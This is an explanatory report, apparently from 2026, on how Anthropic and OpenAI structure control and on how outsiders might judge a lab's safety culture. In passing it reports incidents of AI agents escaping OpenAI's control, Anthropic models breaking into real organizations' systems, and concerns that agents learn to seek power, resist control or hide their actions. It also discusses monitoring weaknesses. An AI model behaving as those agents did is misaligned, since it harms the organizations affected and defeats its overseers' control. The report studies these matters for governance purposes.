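| LeCun and Pineau, Meta, 2025 | They resigned; Zuckerberg chose a new leader | Wang, for the new lab | Zuckerberg controls the company | No |
| xAI's founders, 2025–26 | Some resigned; Musk suggested that he had chosen to lose others | Musk stayed in charge | Musk controls the company | No |
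| Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind | They resigned | Hassabis stayed in charge | None | No |

None of the 15 cases fully fits the claim, and two partly fit. In eight, people simply resigned. The result would change if, for example, documents showed that OpenAI dismissed the safety executive for opposing erotica and gave her job to someone who had ignored similar warnings. It would also matter if OpenAI's present leaders received written warnings that Astra's reasoning was becoming harder to monitor and released it without addressing those warnings. Korbak had worked on the cause of that problem, but the public does not know what he or anyone else told the leaders before the release.

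The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI may have weakened the people best placed to object to a dangerous release. Between 2024 and 2026, under the same chief executive, it closed three safety teams, put the rest of its safety organization under a research executive, and dismissed at least four people who worked on safety.

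## Can trusts, nonprofit control and special shares protect cautious leadership?

Special shares and nonprofit control can stop investors from voting out a chief executive, whether cautious or reckless. At Anthropic, a trust has the power to choose most of the directors, and the founders choose the rest. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors of its commercial company, and one of the nonprofit's committees can halt the release of a model. Neither design would keep staff from threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

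### Who votes on what at Anthropic

An ordinary share gives its owner part of the company's profits and a vote. Anthropic has divided these rights among five classes of shares, which it described in an amended filing two days before it went public in November 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Part of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
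| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. On these matters, the founders' single Class F share carries more voting power than all the Class A shares combined, however many Anthropic sells. It carries no vote on the trust's four directors. Anthropic planned to issue this share just before completing the offering, and it announced the completion on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

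The founders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah) must act as a group. If no majority of them agrees, according to Lichtenberg, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders back one candidate for director, three back another, and the seventh abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes go to the first candidate, so do 70% of the founders' votes, and the ordinary shareholders have decided the election. The founders can resist impatient shareholders only while at least four of them agree.

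Each founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. A founder who keeps that pledge will have less to gain from a dangerous but profitable gamble. But each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

A public benefit corporation's directors may put safety ahead of profit but don't have to, so it matters who picks them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as Anthropic's main addition to that legal form. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it wanted trustees with no financial interest in the company, who could weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

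Elsewhere, Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice, but they cannot order the company to delay a model.

Four of the five trustee seats were filled in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. That would matter less if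 the trustees chose directors who understood AI safety.

### When employees can vote

Employees' Class E shares are part of a check on the trust. According to Popular AI, the shares carry votes on "specified protections", and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

This arrangement could restrain both the trustees and the founders. If the trustees made a decision that most people at Anthropic thought disastrous, the founders could seek the employees' support. But the employees could refuse to help if the founders wanted to escape the trust's supervision. The founders would have much more power if they could overrule the trust on their own.

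How well an employee vote works as a check depends on which decisions go to employees and how large a majority they need. Employees aren't neutral, because many own shares whose price could fall if the company became more cautious. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff took Altman's side within three days, although few knew why the directors had dismissed him. A secret ballot would at least measure opinion better than an open letter that colleagues watch one another sign.

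### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, including the election of three directors.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also have three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third would come up for election each year. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors of such a board only for serious misconduct or a similar cause. Companies have often used this structure to slow hostile takeovers.

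At Anthropic, the staggered terms would be a backup while the trust still chose four directors, because ordinary shareholders could not elect a majority. The terms would matter much more if the trust lost its power. The trust's share has no expiration date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the share passes to someone with no duty to the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the company's rules about its public purpose, but those rules leave a lot of discretion and would be weak protection against a new owner who appointed directors to favor profit.

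A cautious chief executive who succeeded the founders would therefore depend mostly on the trustees. That may be safer than depending on shareholders, but the trust would be operating for the first time without founders who shared its stated purpose.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The trust chose Narasimhan, and loops infers from the other seats that it also chose Liddell. If so, the founders cannot vote either of them off the board.

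Someone who has run a drug company knows what it is like to decide whether a useful product is too dangerous to sell. But it isn't clear that the committee, or even the whole board, would make that decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If the committee can only ask questions and advise, its influence over releases will depend on how seriously the chief executive takes it, unless the other directors will back it against him.

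### How OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company

When OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft's stake. That percentage would not give the Foundation control. Its control comes from special shares that carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors. (OpenAI calls these Class N shares, although Anthropic uses the same name for shares with almost no votes at all.)

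The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities, and OpenAI made concessions to get them to accept it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a critical review of the restructuring, called this the most important of 20 concessions.

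As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's directors must balance safety against stockholders' interests. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and people can disagree about what that requires. A director might vote to release a risky model, believing that a delay would help a less careful competitor. The rule also applies only if directors recognize that a decision concerns safety, and they might not if executives present it as a question of sales.

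The agreement also makes it harder for investors to take control gradually. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, agree to a sale, or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a material reduction in its own rights, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The notice gives the state time to object, but the agreement does not give it an automatic veto.

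The agreement gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors, but does not describe its power to remove them as "sole". Other shareholders might therefore also have some right to remove directors. If they used it, the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

The only parties to the agreement are OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes under it. An employee who believed that directors had put profit ahead of safety could complain to the attorney general, but the agreement would not give them the right to sue. The strength of the promises therefore depends partly on how much interest future attorneys general take in them.

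### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

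The power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because nobody can write a test for every danger in advance. If engineers noticed a model behaving strangely in a way no threshold covered, executives could not answer the committee just by saying the model had passed its tests.

Under the agreement, the committee must also have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If executives need the committee's approval before a major release, they have to persuade it that the model is safe. But if the committee steps in only when something worries it, it has to make the case for stopping, as engineers did the night before Challenger's launch. By the time Altman has approved a model, business partners may be waiting and the publicity ready, so objecting would take some courage.

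The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the commercial company, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings and must receive the safety information that its directors receive. This access gives him a better chance of noticing a false report than the directors had in 2023, when they had few ways to check what Altman told them about safety reviews. He would still miss a problem that executives had kept from both boards.

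KPBS (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the nonprofit's safety committee to have a "pretty active role". Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to publish much.

The agreement does not mention who leads or staffs the safety teams, so it is unclear whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to put those teams under a research executive in July 2026, or to dismiss three safety researchers that autumn. If the committee can stop a model but cannot prevent the loss of the people who understand its dangers, it might use its power too late, or not at all.

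### Why Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board

In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he joined because he believed AI might soon improve so fast that people would permanently lose control of it. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but said these numbers were his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

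The first part of his argument is that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make the next improvement faster. He thought algorithms might improve more within six months of full automation than they had in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He was very unsure when full automation would arrive, and thought it could take several months or several years.

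Second, developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible. An agent might learn that it can earn more by gaining power, resisting human control or hiding what it has done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this was more than a theoretical possibility. Faster progress would make the problem harder to solve and more dangerous.

He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down if necessary. He said the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders were taking these dangers seriously. But he asked outsiders not to treat his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge the company by what they could verify.

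Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a promise that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. In May 2026 the two boards differed by only one person, so OpenAI had to find someone else. Christiano's appointment in September apparently met the requirement several weeks before the deadline.

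The promise explains why the Foundation needed another director, but not why it chose one who had said publicly that OpenAI was not doing enough, when it could easily have found someone less worried. The choice is good evidence that the Foundation's directors were willing to hear from a critic. It isn't yet evidence that they will vote with him, which would matter most when stopping a release was expensive.

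### How independent are the people in charge?

The most obvious weakness at OpenAI is that the same people sit on both boards. As directors of the Foundation, they are supposed to supervise a company they also help run. Aprill thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the Foundation mainly giving out grants. But she says that, for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

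OpenAI can reply that the law requires these directors to serve the mission, that they receive annual training in what this means, and that Kolter and Christiano are directors only of the Foundation. The training is unlikely to help much if a director is reluctant to reverse a decision at the Foundation that they have just supported at the company. Kolter and Christiano are more useful because they have no such decision to defend, but they would still need the support of directors who sit on both boards.

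Shared directors have the advantage of knowing the company well. A completely separate Foundation board might depend on summaries from executives, as many hospital boards do. A reasonable compromise would be for most members of the safety committee to serve only the Foundation, while the rest kept it informed about the business.

At Anthropic, critics worry more about how the trust began, because the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

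The founders' early influence has probably weakened. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and both Bernanke and Stubbs joined in 2026. But people who choose their own successors tend to pick people they agree with, so if the first trustees trusted the founders too much, their successors may too.

The founders also influence the rest of the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominations and governance committee does not have to be independent. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL. The trust has the final say over its four seats, but she can still influence how the board governs itself.

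Popular AI objects that Anthropic's design gives too much authority to a small group. Anthropic answers, in a filing quoted by KSL, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of the seven founders today, but they could change their minds or be wrong about how much danger is acceptable. The trust makes this less worrying than Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, because the founders cannot choose a majority of Anthropic's directors.

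### Who can remove the safeguards?

Even independent trustees can do little if others can abolish their powers. Well before Anthropic went public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the details of the trust, which stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust.

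In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's corporate charter that lets investors abolish the trust, and concluded that this power must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a voting agreement that might affect how the trust chose directors was public, and loops wanted Anthropic to publish both without waiting for the IPO. The public needs to see their terms to know how strong the trust is, because a trustee who knows that investors can abolish the trust may avoid any decision that would provoke them.

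Defenders of the trust can reasonably say that there should be a lawful way to stop the trustees if they become corrupt or incompetent. Nobody outside the trust elects them, and Anthropic describes the design as an experiment. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties. That is better than letting investors change it alone, although a change would still be possible if founders and employees wanted it too.

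The OpenAI Foundation's own directors can give up its special shares. They would probably have to notify California's attorney general first, since this would be a change of control. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

California's agreement can end only if both parties consent in writing. An attorney general could refuse, but might find that hard if OpenAI said the rules were causing job losses in the state. The agreement credits OpenAI with creating thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefits in California each year.

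### If a board dismissed its chief executive tomorrow

The table compares the main pressures on OpenAI's directors in November 2023 with what would probably happen if either company's board dismissed its chief executive now.

| Pressure in 2023 | OpenAI now | Anthropic now |
|---|---|---|
| Investors wanted the chief executive back | They cannot appoint directors, but can refuse to provide more money | They cannot outvote the founders or the trust, but can sell their shares |
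| Staff threatened to leave together | Not blocked | Not blocked, and staff can also vote on some matters |
| Microsoft offered them jobs | Not blocked; rivals could do the same | Not blocked; Amazon, Google and others could do the same |
| Directors could not explain their decision well | Better access to information may help | Depends on how well the directors prepare |
| Directors gave up their seats in a deal | Not blocked | Not blocked, but the trust would choose replacements for its own directors |

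Investors had no formal right to reinstate Altman in 2023, and they would have none today. Under OpenAI's rule about the mission, directors must ignore investors' losses in a decision about safety, so they would now have a better answer to investors who complained. But this would help only if the directors had dismissed Altman over safety and were willing to say so. In 2023 they gave his lack of candor as the reason, and a court might not treat that as a safety issue.

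The Foundation would also have a reason to hesitate that it did not have in the same form in 2023. It owns 26% of the company, so a collapse in OpenAI's value would destroy much of the money it could spend on charity. A director could regard that loss as a harm to humanity as well as to investors. The rule against considering stockholders' interests in safety decisions should prevent this, but the Foundation is itself a stockholder, so its directors would have to disregard their own organization's stake.

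Altman would have at least as many places to go as he did in 2023. Microsoft could repeat its offer, and other companies now have large AI labs and plenty of computers. OpenAI now buys computing from more suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to shut the company down, but they could still hire its staff.

If the three Anthropic directors whom the founders can elect supported Dario Amodei, dismissing him by a simple majority of a full board would take all four of the trust's directors. One of those four seats was still empty in early October, so the other three could not have outvoted the founders' three. The trustees can prevent such a tie by filling the seat, and they can replace any of their directors who refuses to act.

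The founders' 50.1% would not let them reverse a dismissal, because they cannot remove the trust's directors. They could make a dismissal very damaging, though, by resigning with Amodei or by asking employees to help them overrule the trust where the rules allow. Anthropic's employees might be able to weaken the trust without threatening to quit, as OpenAI's staff had to do to defeat their board. In that respect, a popular chief executive at Anthropic could be harder to keep out than Altman was.

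Amazon and Google could offer jobs to Anthropic's researchers, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's. Rijo found that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue, so a mass departure that hurt sales might also reduce the money Anthropic had to survive it. Public investors would add a new kind of pressure, because employees could watch the share price fall and see how much the board's decision was costing them.

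These pressures would protect a cautious chief executive only if the staff and suppliers wanted that person to stay. If Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei for delaying a profitable model, employees who agreed with the delay could threaten to leave, and the founders could support them. But if the employees were tired of losing customers to OpenAI, they might welcome a bolder successor, and only the directors and trustees could protect Amodei.

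## How can outsiders tell whether an AI lab's safety culture is sound?

Outsiders cannot yet tell with much confidence. They can read a lab's published policies, outside evaluators' reports and accounts from staff, but any of these can make a lab look better or worse than it is. A staff survey would measure safety climate more directly, but no frontier AI lab is known to have published one. Boards need this information too, because a cautious chief executive may depend on the staff's support.

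### What companies promise in their safety policies

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50% for moderate detail and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%.

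Three of the criteria were about culture.

| Criterion | Highest scores | What earned them | Some low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated commitment | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% | Statements that the risks are serious and the company will reduce them | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% |
| Risk culture in daily work | NVIDIA, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% | Safety drills and interviews with engineers at NVIDIA | Eight of the twelve companies, 10% or lower |
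| Freedom to speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90%; Microsoft and xAI, 75% | Ways to report problems, often with anonymity or protection from retaliation | OpenAI, 25% |

Some of these points were easy to earn. Anthropic got its 50% for risk culture by requiring regular information security training, which teaches staff to protect secrets but not to question a release. SaferAI, which conducted the study, helped the Emirati company G42 with its framework, so G42's high scores warrant extra caution.

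The researchers graded only the frameworks because these are formal commitments, and because companies publish very different amounts of other material. They acknowledge that a careful company with a short document will score badly, and that a company can score well on detailed promises it breaks. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. The grades also don't show whether a promised process works, so a company could earn points for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI.

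Even a company that kept every promise might have a poor safety culture, because managers cannot simply install a good one. Kroll and colleagues argue that culture affects which safety actions seem possible and legitimate to staff, but does not by itself make those actions happen. In experiments on teams, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the objections were not sincere. A lab can easily appoint an official critic, but the appointment will achieve little if managers never change a decision in response to the critic.

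Outsiders may learn more from changes to a policy than from the policy itself. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which makes the decision easier to judge, but the new policy commits the company to less than the old one did.

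California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models in August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is.

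METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

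A low risk rating of this kind is weak evidence of a good safety culture. A laboratory that handles only harmless microbes is unlikely to start an epidemic, however careless its staff are. The rating will become less reassuring as Anthropic's models become more capable, unless the company's safeguards also improve.

For this review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but did neither.

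METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

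That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, argues that AI companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

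Evaluators can also improve a lab's safety without publishing anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. While collecting records for the evaluator METR in August, it found a fourth incident in records the search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

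How a lab handles small warnings is probably better evidence of its safety culture than how many incidents it reports. Anthropic missed an incident, but it disclosed the mistake and searched much more widely, as a high-reliability organization would. However, it used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million records flagged by the first stage of the search, so a weakness in Claude could have hidden something. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from the escaped agents in May 2026 but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

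### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that they received company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the company. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

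In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's broad access at Anthropic seems better suited to judging culture, because an evaluator who is free to look around may notice a problem that nobody thought to put in a contract. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four groups are less likely to share the same blind spot or the same friendships. A delay that lasted until after a release could matter a great deal.

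One of the main objections to METR is that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR itself has acknowledged. It also shares a building with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) cites these ties in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

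METR's October review criticized Anthropic's methods and monitoring, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. It is harder to answer Rosenbacke and colleagues' point that evaluators can inspect and warn but have no authority to stop anything. They suggest that labs publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. That number would be useful, although managers could inflate it by proposing reckless plans and then agreeing to moderate them.

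*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, besides examining models, auditors interview staff, read governance records and periodically reassess a company's safety culture. It defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible.

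### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees see things that evaluators miss, such as how a manager reacts to bad news. In his *Atlantic* essay, David Robinson argued that OpenAI lacks the redundancy of nuclear plants and airports, where other safeguards should keep one mistake from causing a disaster.

Redundant safeguards can make failures much rarer, but only if they are independent. If two independent reviews each miss one dangerous model in ten, only one in a hundred will get past both. If the reviewers rely on the same faulty test or rush to meet the same deadline, they will tend to miss the same models, and the second review will add little. OpenAI's executives and its Foundation's safety committee both review models, but the committee depends largely on information from the company. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but did not address whether its checks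 are independent.

Criticism from current employees is especially informative, because they have reasons to keep quiet and people who resign in protest are not typical employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, while still working at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's framework rules out contracts that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

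The law protects only some employee reports about safety. California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

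SB 53 lets protected employees go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but it does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR. An engineer on a product team who notices a skipped safety review might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. It is also doubtful that SB 53 would have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, at least for what they told METR.

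### What a safety climate survey asks

A survey can reach employees who would never resign or write an essay. *A descriptive analysis of the Fire service Organizational Culture of Safety (FOCUS)* (Raposa, Geczik and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 9,078 American firefighters in 89 departments. Earlier studies tested the survey and found that departments' climate scores were related to safety behavior and injuries.

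The survey has seven questions about how committed the department's leaders are to safety and seven about how much the immediate supervisor supports it. Firefighters answer on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers multiply the average by 20, so a score of 80 means "agree" and the lowest possible score is 20. Other questions cover whether leaders share information, whether staff take part in decisions, and whether people feel able to take risks such as admitting a mistake.

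Supervisors scored 83 on average, and all 89 departments fell between 75 and 92. Department leaders averaged 69, with scores from 42 to 92. In the department with the lowest score for leaders, firefighters came close to disagreeing that their leaders were committed to safety. If AI labs are similar, surveying staff only about their immediate supervisors would miss most of the difference between a good lab and a bad one.

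The fire service survey also has weaknesses. Departments volunteered for it, so they may care more about safety than most. On average, 57% of a department's members responded, but in one department only 6% did. Scores for leaders' commitment and leaders' communication correlated at 0.97, so firefighters may mostly have been expressing one general opinion of their bosses.

No AI lab is known to have published a survey like this. xAI mentions in its framework that it may survey employees, but about future developments in AI. A lab could not use the fire service's questions unchanged, because firefighters mostly face the danger themselves, while AI researchers may endanger people they will never meet. A lab might instead ask employees whether managers would postpone a profitable release after an unclear safety test, or whether an employee could report a problem to METR without harming their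 career.

### How repeated surveys could test the chain of influence

Researchers could use such a survey to test whether funders and boards change a lab's safety climate. An outside body would ask people at several labs the same questions every six months, publish the results, and keep individual answers confidential. Researchers would need several rounds of results from before any change of leader to see whether the climate was already getting worse.

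Suppose one lab's score for its leaders' commitment to safety falls from 70 to 60 in the year after a new chief executive arrives. At labs that kept their leaders, the average falls from 72 to 68, perhaps because competition has increased everywhere. The new leader might then explain six of the ten points. If the leader is the cause, scores for senior management should fall before scores for immediate supervisors, because chief executives mostly affect front-line staff through the managers in between.

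Researchers should make the same comparison after a large investment that does not change who is in charge. If scores also fall then, the funder may be influencing safety through budgets or targets. The survey cannot show why a board chose a particular leader, so researchers would still need documents or testimony to find out.

Resignations could hide a decline in safety culture. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 employees score its leaders at 80 and the other 40 score them at 40, for an average of 64. If half of the critics resign, the average rises to 70, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a realistic danger, because firefighters who rated their leaders' commitment poorly were much more likely to want to leave the profession. Researchers should therefore track the same people over time and survey those who leave.

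Managers could also coach staff to give good answers, especially if investors or regulators started rewarding high scores. Researchers could guard against this by comparing the scores with records of delayed releases, skipped reviews and decisions that changed after an objection.

The biggest problem is that there are so few frontier AI labs. A survey of 200 people at one lab could estimate its average score to within about three points if individual scores typically varied by 20. But if labs' averages often move by five points a year for other reasons, a six-point fall after one change of leader proves little about the leader's effect, and surveying more people at the same lab won't help. Researchers would need to combine data from many changes of leader, probably by including virus laboratories, universities and other research institutions that agreed to ask some of the same questions.
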